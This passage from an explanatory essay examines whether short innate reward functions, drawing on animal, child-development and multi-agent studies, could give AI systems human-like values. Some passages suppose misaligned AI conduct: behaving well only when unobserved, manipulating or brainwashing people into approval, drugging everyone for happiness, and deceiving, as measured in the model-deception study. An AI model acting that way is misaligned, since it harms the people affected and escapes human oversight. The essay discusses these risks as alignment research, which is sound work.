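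Populations with both evolution and learning were more likely to survive to the end of the simulation than populations with only one of them. Ackley and Littman also followed one successful population for much longer and found that good inborn behaviour could shield bad judgements from selection. For instance, a creature born avoiding predators could survive even if its judging network rated predators as good. Copying only that creature's reward function would reproduce the mistake without the behaviour that made it harmless.

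Satinder Singh and colleagues asked which reward function a designer should choose if fitness is already defined. Singh, Lewis and colleagues, in *Intrinsically Motivated Reinforcement Learning*, call this the optimal reward problem. For each candidate reward function, they let a learner live in a range of environments, and they score the candidate by the learner's average fitness:

best reward = the r that maximises the average of F(life of a learner trained on r)

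Here F is fitness, which the learner never sees. Setting the reward function r equal to F is often not the best choice. In one experiment, the learner lived on a small grid with two boxes, fitness depended only on eating, and the boxes held food only in the second half of its life. The best reward functions also rewarded the learner for opening boxes, so the learner practised opening them while they were empty and was ready when the food appeared.

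A learner with unlimited time and computing power wouldn't need this help from its reward function. The best reward function depends on the learner's limits, so the best one for a human brain may not be the best for an artificial network. But an earlier paper, *Where Do Rewards Come From?* by Singh, Lewis and Barto, showed that even in simple problems a range of reward functions can do better than rewarding fitness directly. This suggests that the search for a good reward function has many acceptable answers, at least for learning to find food in a tiny world.

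*Evolving Intrinsic Motivations for Altruistic Behavior* (Wang, Hughes and colleagues, 2018) tested a harder case, caring about others, in two games where five players collect apples. In Cleanup, apples stop growing unless somebody leaves the orchard to clean the water supply, which earns no reward. In Harvest, apples grow back only near other apples, so if players pick as fast as they can, they ruin the orchard for everyone.

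Each player's reward was its own score plus the output of a tiny network. The inputs to this network were the rewards that all five players had recently received, with older rewards counting less. The network has only 14 adjustable numbers, which take up 56 bytes at ordinary precision. Players learned how to behave while they played, and evolution adjusted the 14 numbers more slowly, in a population of 50 players. The researchers varied who played with whom and whose success counted:

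| Arrangement | Cleanup | Harvest |
|---|---|---|
| No social reward, random partners | group total near 0 | group total about 400 |
| No social reward, cooperative players grouped together | no better | no better |
| Each player has its own social reward, random partners | no better | moderately better |
| Each player has its own social reward, cooperative players grouped together | much better | much better |
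| All five share one social reward, selected by the group's total | much better | much better |

The players in the third row could have evolved rewards that made them cooperate, since their network had the same form as in the last two rows. But selection favoured players who collected more for themselves, which worked against such rewards. The search succeeded when cooperative players met each other, or when a social reward spread according to how well it worked for a whole group. So how hard it is to find a short reward function can depend on how the search scores candidates, even when the candidates are the same.

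The two games also favoured different rewards. In Cleanup, it was enough to reward players when other players were rewarded. In Harvest, the evolved network combined two large weights of opposite sign, which may have discouraged players from picking too many apples. A social reward evolved in one setting may therefore not suit another.

The search was also easier than evolution's in two ways. Players inherited learned behaviour from successful players instead of starting each life from scratch. They also received exact information about how much reward the others were getting. A child has to infer her friend's reward from smiles, tears and words, so the 56 bytes leave out the detectors that a human version would need. Even with these advantages, the final networks took 150 million training steps.

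### What automated search can do now

Developers can now automate parts of this search. In 2023, researchers from Nvidia and several universities introduced Eureka, which uses a language model to write reward functions as code. Eureka trains a simulated robot on each candidate, then gives the language model the results and prompts it to improve the code. Its rewards beat those written by human experts on 83 per cent of 29 robot tasks. Each run tried only about 80 candidates. The language model had already learned a lot about programming and physics, so it rarely had to guess at random.

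Learning rules, the other half of a learner's innate specification, can also be found by search. In October 2025, Google DeepMind researchers described DiscoRL in Nature. They trained many artificial agents in many environments and gradually adjusted the rule by which all the agents learned. The final rule beat the leading human-designed rules on a standard set of 57 Atari games, and also worked well in games that hadn't been used to develop it.

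These results weaken the argument that a good answer can't be found simply because the search space is large. But both searches had a reliable measure of success, such as whether a robot hand had turned an object or how many points an agent had scored. There is no comparable measure of whether a system will still care about people after it becomes more capable. The choice of measure mattered a great deal even in Wang and colleagues' apple games, so a faster search could just as well produce systems that score highly on the wrong measure.

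### Small genetic changes that make animals more social

Evidence from animals suggests that social drives may be easier to adjust than the previous numbers imply. Prairie voles form lasting pairs, while their relatives the meadow voles usually don't. In 2004, Miranda Lim, Larry Young and colleagues used a virus to increase the activity of one gene in part of male meadow voles' forebrains, giving them more receptors for the hormone vasopressin there. The males then spent more time huddling with a familiar partner than with a stranger, which moved their behaviour some way towards pair bonding.

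Meadow voles already had vasopressin, a reward system, and a way to recognise other voles. The extra receptors changed how these parts worked together, so this gene does not contain the instructions for a bond. The gene is also a poor guide to which species pair up, because a stretch of DNA near it, once proposed as the switch for monogamy, is present in many voles that don't form pairs.

Oxytocin, a related hormone, had seemed even more important, because drugs that block its receptor prevent prairie voles from bonding. But in 2023, Devanand Manoli, Nirao Shah and colleagues reported that prairie voles bred without a working oxytocin receptor still formed pairs and raised young. Other systems may compensate when the receptor is missing from the start of life, or the drugs may also have affected other receptors.

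This finding is a reason to hope that the target is broad, since the drive survived the loss of a part that researchers had considered essential. But it also suggests that the drive may be hard to copy from a short list of parts. If several systems can support the same bond, removing them one at a time may make each look unnecessary.

In humans, the clearest example is Williams syndrome, in which one copy of about 26 neighbouring genes on chromosome 7 is missing. People with the syndrome are often exceptionally friendly and eager to approach strangers. People with an extra copy of the same region often have social anxiety. So changing the number of copies seems to raise or lower sociability.

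But Williams syndrome also usually involves intellectual disability, and often heart problems and anxiety. A strong desire to approach people is only one part of caring about them well. Many people with the syndrome find it difficult to keep friends, and their trust in strangers can make them easy to exploit.

Dogs may have changed in the same part of the genome. In 2017, Bridgett vonHoldt and colleagues compared 18 dogs with 10 wolves that were used to people. Insertions of DNA in and around two genes from the Williams region, *GTF2I* and *GTF2IRD1*, were associated with how much the animals sought human company. The sample was small, and dogs differ from wolves in many other ways, so these variants might explain less than they seem to. Still, dogs clearly changed quickly by evolutionary standards. If they separated from wolves 15,000 years ago and a generation takes three years, there have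 been about 5,000 generations. At one bit per generation, selection would have gathered 5,000 bits, or about 16 lines of code, for all the differences between dogs and wolves.

Wolves, however, lived in families, recognised individuals and formed attachments before anyone bred them for friendliness. Dogs also need contact with people as puppies, or they may remain afraid of people. These cases are good evidence that a few changes can redirect social drives that already work, but they are little evidence of how hard it is to find such drives.

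### Reading or designing the answer

Developers might not have to repeat evolution's search for a reward function, because billions of brains already contain a solution. They could try to read it from the brain, perhaps with the help of cell atlases and connection maps, but nobody fully understands how the brain encodes it.

Even an incomplete reading would help a lot, and knowing which parts work independently could be almost as useful as knowing the parts themselves. Suppose researchers worked out 950 of the 1,000 bits. The remaining 50 would still allow about 10¹⁵ combinations, too many to test one by one. But if those 50 bits formed five blocks of ten that could be tested independently, about 5,000 tries would be enough.

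Byrnes guesses that humans have about 30 separate innate social reactions, and he guesses that Cannell expects about five. If developers had a list of candidates and only needed to decide which to include, five candidates would give 32 combinations and 30 would give about a billion. To identify the reactions, Cannell expects developers to get quite a lot from the existing neuroscience literature, and then to do a lot of testing and improvement in simulated worlds. Byrnes thinks that most of this literature doesn't answer the questions that matter, and that identifying the reactions will take a large research project.

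Developers might also build brain-like AI before they learn how social drives work. In *[Intro to brain-like-AGI safety] 3. Two subsystems*, Byrnes says researchers could plausibly understand the steering subsystem well enough to build such AI within a decade or two, and he thinks intelligence doesn't require social drives.

The alternative is to design a social reward without copying the brain. In the apple games, a hand-designed aversion to unequal rewards did about as well as the best evolved networks, so evolution doesn't always produce a better result. A designer can also use knowledge that selection can't, such as why an earlier attempt failed. But both approaches still require testing whether the learner has acquired the intended values, and neither makes that easier.

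### How to tell whether the target is broad or narrow

Researchers could measure breadth directly in artificial learners. They would pick 1,000 reward functions at random from a family of social reward functions and train a learner with each. Then they would check which learners help others when they lose something by it and nobody is watching, including in situations unlike those in training. If 300 did, the target would be broad for that family and that kind of learner. If none did, the researchers could be fairly confident that fewer than 0.3 per cent of the family works, but one in 10,000 might still be enough for an automated search.

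Researchers could also start with a reward function that works and change one part at a time. Halving the reward for smiles might make little difference, while removing the rule that turns off a reward during a fight might stop the whole function from working. In that case, a search would have to get the structure of the drives nearly right but could set their strengths roughly. The experiment could also test shard theory's claim that moderate changes do little harm.

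People inherit quite different levels of sociability, fearfulness and interest in status, and most still come to care about their friends and families. This suggests that the strengths of the drives don't have to be exact. These differences provide less evidence about the drives' structure, because nearly everyone inherits the same basic set.

Comparing species can help answer that question. Pair bonds evolved separately in birds, voles and some monkeys, so there must be more than one path to them. If these animals turned out to use quite different detectors and rules to produce similar bonds, the target would look broader. If researchers found the same few circuits each time, the animals might have adapted machinery from a common ancestor, and developers would have more reason to copy that machinery closely.

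## Whether compact rewards produce human-like values

Developers who copied the human reward function, or wrote another short one, would need to know whether it would work as well in their system as the human one does in most people. That depends on how much of people's values comes from the rewards, and how much from the brain and upbringing that go with them.

### Belrose and Pope's case for optimism

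The machine learning researcher Nora Belrose argues in *AI pause will likely backfire* (2023) that the brain's reward system adjusts circuits by simple rules, and that nearly everyone ends up with some of the same motives, such as empathy for friends, parental feelings and a wish for revenge. The rewards behind these motives must be simple enough to fit in the genome, and they are easy to trick. She concludes that similarly simple rewards could give an AI system decent values, at least up to human level.

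She also thinks developers have better tools than evolution had. They can read and change every connection in an artificial network, and gradient descent, the standard training method, calculates how to adjust each one to improve performance. They already train chatbots with reward models too large to fit in the genome. "AI is easy to control" (2023), by Belrose and Quintin Pope, also appealed to the simplicity of human drives and put the risk of human extinction from AI at about 1 per cent.

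Byrnes (2023), in *Thoughts on “AI is easy to control” by Pope & Belrose*, agrees that innate drives are simple compared with a large trained network. He guesses that the part related to compassion would take hundreds of lines of pseudocode. But nobody knows what those lines are, and he argues that a simple solution doesn't help if we don't know what it is.

The human case shows that at least one compact reward function leads to kindness in one kind of learner. Most compact reward functions might not. In *We need a field of Reward Function Design*, Byrnes points out that a program rewarded for winning at Othello becomes good at winning, while reversing the sign of the reward makes it good at losing. The two reward functions are equally short. He also points out that a penalty for lying is the same in practice as the much worse-sounding penalty for getting caught lying, because a reward function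 can respond only to the lies it detects.

Byrnes doesn't think a chatbot's reward model copies innate drives either. The model learns from adults' judgements, so it might capture what adults find funny. But he thinks the innate drive behind laughter involves hormone levels and signals in the hypothalamus, and is nothing like an adult's sense of humour. A reward model could still represent adult preferences well, but developers would have to show that directly. Byrnes finds many of the optimists' claims plausible for AI systems trained like the language models of 2023. He mainly disagrees with them about systems that learn more like a brain, from rewards and throughout their lives.

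### Apes and wolves raised by people

If an ordinary upbringing were enough to produce human values, a chimpanzee raised in a human home should acquire many of them. In 1931, the psychologists Winthrop and Luella Kellogg took in Gua, a seven-month-old chimpanzee, and raised her for nine months alongside their baby son Donald, dressing, feeding and cuddling the two in the same way. At first Gua was quicker than Donald to use a spoon and respond to spoken requests, and she became strongly attached to Winthrop, but she never learned to speak. Another home-raised chimpanzee, Viki, learned to sort photographs of people and animals, and put her own picture with the people.

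Growing up in a human home evidently affects whom an ape grows attached to, but it doesn't seem to make the ape as helpful as a child. In 2006, Felix Warneken and Michael Tomasello tested whether 18-month-olds would help an adult who, for example, had dropped a clothes peg or couldn't open a cabinet because his hands were full. Of 24 children, 22 helped at least once, without a reward. Three young chimpanzees raised by people also fetched things the adult was reaching for, but didn't help with the other kinds of problem.

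So human surroundings aren't enough. But three chimpanzees are a very small sample, and chimpanzees differ from children in more than their drives. They develop faster, and their cortex probably has less than half as many neurons. Gua might have lacked the right rewards, the right learning machinery, or both.

Wolves and dogs are a better comparison because their brains are more alike, but the evidence is mixed on whether dogs have a social drive that wolves lack. In 2005, József Topál and colleagues reported that four-month-old dogs treated their owner differently from a stranger in a test of attachment, while hand-raised wolves did not. In 2022, Christina Hansen Wheat and colleagues tested 10 wolves and 12 dogs at 23 weeks, after raising them identically, and found that the wolves, like the dogs, preferred the familiar person. The difference in drives may be smaller than the 2005 results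 suggested, or may appear only at some ages.

### Children in Romanian institutions

The Bucharest Early Intervention Project tested the opposite case, in which children inherit ordinary human drives but grow up without much of the usual care. Charles Nelson, Nathan Fox, Charles Zeanah and colleagues studied 136 children aged 6 to 31 months who lived in Romanian institutions, where a few staff on changing shifts looked after many children. They randomly assigned half to foster families recruited and supported by the project, and the other half to care as usual. They also followed children from the same city who had never lived in an institution.

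Because chance decided who got a foster family, the two groups should have had the same innate drives on average.

| | Care as usual | Foster care | Never in an institution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Securely attached to a caregiver at 3½ years | 18% | 49% | 65% |
| Average IQ at 4½ years | 73 | 81 | 109 |

The children in the first column often moved to families later, so the table probably understates the effect of foster care. Children who joined a foster family before age two were more likely to become securely attached than those who joined one later, which fits the evidence that timing matters.

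When the children were about twelve, the researchers also assessed callous-unemotional traits, such as a lack of guilt and little concern for other people's feelings. These traits are closer to values than secure attachment is. Boys in the foster group had fewer of them than boys in the care-as-usual group. Girls showed no such effect, so the result for boys needs confirmation in another sample.

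This experiment is the best evidence that normal drives aren't enough without suitable input, because few other studies of upbringing can rule out genetic differences between the groups. The institutions deprived children of several things at once, including conversation, play and a stable caregiver, so the experiment doesn't show which of these the drives require.

Byrnes accepts that isolation, malnutrition or lead poisoning can make a child grow up unkind. Otherwise he gives evolution most of the credit for kind adults, and thinks crediting parents is almost as absurd as crediting them with a child's four-chambered heart. The comparison may be reasonable for differences between ordinary homes. But many children in the institutions didn't form secure attachments, even though their hearts grew four chambers, so social development depends much more on the environment than heart development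 does.

### People with psychopathic traits

Some people have much less concern for others than most, even though they grew up in the same societies. Psychopathy is an extreme combination of traits including callousness, lack of guilt and willingness to manipulate people. About 1 per cent of adults have it by the stricter measures.

Genetic differences seem to matter a great deal to how callous a child is. Essi Viding and colleagues (2005) used teachers' ratings of 3,687 pairs of seven-year-old twins and attributed 67 per cent of the difference between highly callous-unemotional children and the rest to genes. They found no effect of the home that twins share. An adoption study by Luke Hyde and colleagues (2016) avoids some of the usual problems with twin estimates. Among 561 adopted children, those whose biological mothers had behaved more antisocially showed more callous behaviour at 27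 months, although most had little or no contact with these mothers. Upbringing also mattered, since children whose adoptive mothers praised and encouraged them more were less callous.

People with psychopathy don't seem to lack moral knowledge. In a study of 109 prisoners, Eyal Aharoni and colleagues (2012) found that those with more psychopathic traits were about as good as the others at telling acts that are wrong in themselves from acts that merely break a rule. Harma Meffert and colleagues (2013) showed 18 offenders with psychopathy and 26 other men films of hands touching, sometimes lovingly and sometimes painfully. When they simply watched, the offenders responded less than the other men in brain areas that are active when people feel such touches themselves. When the researchers asked them to feel what the people in the films felt, much of the difference disappeared.

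If these small studies are right, a person can understand morality, and even empathise when asked, without caring much about others. This supports Byrnes's impression of the sociopaths he has known, but doesn't show whether they lack several specific drives or have a weak version of one crude reward.

The natural evidence therefore suggests that rewards and upbringing both matter:

| Case | Human drives | Ordinary human surroundings | Usual human concern for others |
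|---|---|---|---|
| Most people | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Children in the Romanian institutions | Yes | No | Often reduced |
| People with psychopathic traits | Probably weaker in some respects | Often | No |
| Home-raised chimpanzees | Partly the same | Mostly | Only partly |

### Hand-designed social rewards

Artificial agents allow a cleaner test, because researchers know exactly which rewards they have given them. One early attempt used aversion to unequal outcomes, an idea from economics. In *Inequity aversion improves cooperation in intertemporal social dilemmas*, Edward Hughes and colleagues (2018) gave each of several agents the reward

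own reward − α × (average amount by which others are ahead) − β × (average amount by which it is ahead),

where the averages run over all the other agents. The α term works like envy and the β term like guilt. Amounts depend on recent rewards, with older ones counting less.

Hughes and colleagues tested the agents in the same two apple games that later work used to evolve social rewards. In Cleanup, guilt helped because it gave agents that were ahead a reason to stop collecting apples and clean the water supply. In Harvest, where picking too fast ruins the orchard, envy was more useful. Agents could give up a little reward to reduce another agent's reward by much more, and the envious ones did this to those who took too many apples.

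This one-line rule produces real cooperation, but it doesn't favour anyone's welfare. Suppose one of five agents has 8 apples and the others have 3 each. With α = 5, each agent that is behind loses 5 × (5 ÷ 4), or 6.25, in reward. If one of them picks another apple, its total reward rises by 2.25. If the leader instead loses five apples, the reward of each agent that was behind rises by 6.25, although nobody has gained an apple. An agent that wanted only equality could be content with everyone equally hungry.

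Natasha Jaques and colleagues (2019) tested a different reward in *Social Influence as Intrinsic Motivation for Multi-Agent Deep Reinforcement Learning*. An agent got extra reward when its action changed what another agent was likely to do. This influence was measured as the difference between the other agent's probable response to that action and its average response across all the actions the first agent could have taken. In the game Cleanup, one agent learned to move only when there were apples, and another learned to treat its movement as a signal. As a group, the agents did better than agents with no social reward.

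But influence can be helpful or harmful. Suppose an agent shouts half the time, and its companion runs left 90 per cent of the time after a shout and 10 per cent of the time after silence. Each shout then earns the agent about 0.53 bits of influence, whether it is a warning or a threat. Influence probably led to cooperation in the apple games because agents there had good reasons to heed useful signals.

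These results are old and come from small simulated worlds, but a similar idea has since been tried with language models. Marc Carauleanu and colleagues (2024) trained models to process statements about themselves and about others in more similar ways, hoping to make them less deceptive. In the main test, a burglar asked the model where a valuable object was. Misleading answers fell from 74 to 17 per cent in a model with 7 billion parameters, and from 100 per cent to 9 and 3 per cent in two larger ones. However, the test measured honesty rather than kindness, since an honest answer would help the burglar. All three models had also already learned about people from human writing, so the results don't show what a short training signal could do in a learner that started from scratch.

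### Byrnes's sympathy and approval rewards

Byrnes has since tried to fill in the part of the reward function that produces compassion. He proposed a brain circuit for it in *Neuroscience of human social instincts* (2024), and later described the circuit's effects as a small set of rewards. "Sympathy Reward" makes it pleasant to think that a friend is happy and unpleasant to think that the friend is suffering. "Approval Reward" is the special case in which the friend is thinking about you. It leads people to want their friends and idols to like them, and eventually to take pride in being a certain kind of person.

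*Social drives 1* (2025) estimates that humans have "probably dozens" of innate drives. It also suggests why a reward for smiles might not be enough. On Byrnes's account, a learned desire lasts only if it keeps predicting reward. The boy's concern for Mrs Adeyemi should therefore fade after she moves away, when it no longer leads to smiles or sweets. Sympathy Reward could sustain it, because the thought that she is well would itself be rewarding.

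Byrnes doesn't expect these rewards to solve the problem if developers simply copy them. Byrnes (2026), in *Notes on technical alignment via human-like social drives*, notes that an AI system wouldn't grow up in a human body, in a human culture or at human speed. He would also leave out two related human rewards, one for seeing enemies suffer and one for provoking them. And he describes several ways in which even the nicer rewards could go wrong:

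- A very powerful system with only Sympathy Reward might put everyone on a heroin drip. Approval Reward should work against this by making the system proud of respecting people's wishes.
- The system might care about the wrong things. Humans seem to recognise each other through innate cues such as faces, voices and ways of walking. A copy of these cues could leave out people or include teddy bears.
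- People may behave well partly because they can imagine getting caught. Byrnes says that when he is tempted to lie, he pictures the shame of being found out. A system that knew nobody could catch it might lose this restraint, or might brainwash people into admiring it.

He is undecided about the last problem. People can also care how they would look to Jesus or a cartoon character, neither of whom they could manipulate into approving of them. That kind of pride might persist even in someone with great power. But people sometimes behave much worse when nobody can hold them accountable, and pride may need occasional correction from real people.

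Approval Reward also makes a person's values depend heavily on the people around them. Byrnes gives the example of a child who takes pride in knowing everything about Disney princesses because the popular older children do. With the same reward, a child who grew up among people who admired cruelty might take pride in being cruel. So even if Byrnes has found the right rewards, developers would still have to decide whose approval the system should want.

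*6 reasons why “alignment-is-hard” discourse seems alien to human intuitions, and vice-versa* (2025) uses Approval Reward to explain why people aren't ruthless. If this explanation is right, we can learn little about a system without this reward from Belrose's evidence on human development. But the circuit is still a hypothesis, and Byrnes says it needs support from maps of the brain's connections and other experiments. So far he has described what the rewards should do, but he hasn't provided code that anyone has used to train a learner.

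### Judging human values by human standards

A more basic problem with treating humans as a success is that the process that gave us our values also gave us the standards by which we judge them. If evolution had produced intelligent creatures that cared only about their own clan, they might see clan loyalty in nearly all their children and conclude that simple rewards reliably produce good values.

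Suppose 1,000 planets each have an intelligent species shaped by a different short reward function, and each species mostly approves of its own values. We would approve of ours whether 900 of these species were kind by our standards or only we were. So we can't infer from our approval of human values which of these cases is closer to the truth.

*Evolution Solved Alignment (what sharp left turn?)* argues that humans are a success by evolution's standard because there are so many of them. One commenter replied that evolution selects for genes that become more common relative to others, and that many people knowingly have fewer children than they could. The commenter argued that if we choose the target after seeing the result, every search will count as a success. Belrose avoids this mistake by saying that people are aligned with the values their reward system predictably produces, not with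 evolution. But by that definition, a reward system that predictably produced cruelty would also count as a success.

The evidence that people develop consistent values still holds. Most people in very different societies love their children and feel for their friends, and we can check this without assuming that it is good. This suggests that reproducing the whole human combination of rewards, brain and upbringing could produce similar values, but it is much weaker evidence about what happens when one part is changed.

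Other animals give us a less biased sample of reward functions, because we don't need to share their values to study them. Chimpanzees and bonobos are each other's closest relatives and have similar brains. In 2014, Michael Wilson and colleagues compiled records from 18 chimpanzee communities and found 152 known or suspected killings of other chimpanzees. In four bonobo communities, they found one suspected killing. Researchers had watched the bonobos for much less time, but the gap in observation time is far too small to explain the difference. The two species also live in different forests with different food supplies, so their drives may not fully explain it. Still, the comparison suggests that learners this similar can treat strangers very differently.

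### An experiment that could test sufficiency

Researchers could test the claim by writing down a short set of social rewards in advance, such as a working version of Byrnes's two, and training artificial learners on it from scratch. The learners should not see any human writing, because they might learn human values from it. Throughout training, they would interact with simulated companions that have their own needs and can suffer losses.

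One group of learners would have the social rewards and attentive companions. A second would have the same companions but no social rewards, like an extreme version of the home-raised apes. A third would have the social rewards but spend its early life mostly alone, like the children in Bucharest. Researchers would then check whether each learner makes a real sacrifice to help a companion when nobody can see, when the companion has moved away and can't help in return, and when the learner has become far more powerful than everyone else.

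| Result | What it would suggest |
|---|---|
| Only the first group helps in every test, and this holds for several learning algorithms | The short specification is enough, given suitable company |
| The third group helps too | The rewards need little from upbringing |
| The second group helps as much as the first | The social rewards weren't needed |
| The first group helps only when someone is watching, or when it is weak | The rewards produced good behaviour but not concern for others |
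| The first group helps with one learning algorithm but not another | The rewards depend on details of the learner |

Another useful test would give some learners companions who approve of cruelty. If these learners became cruel, the specification would be enough to produce human-like values only when combined with a carefully chosen community.

If all 100 learners in the first group passed every test, researchers could be fairly confident that fewer than about 3 per cent of such learners would fail the same tests. More capable learners, or learners in situations the tests left out, could fail more often.
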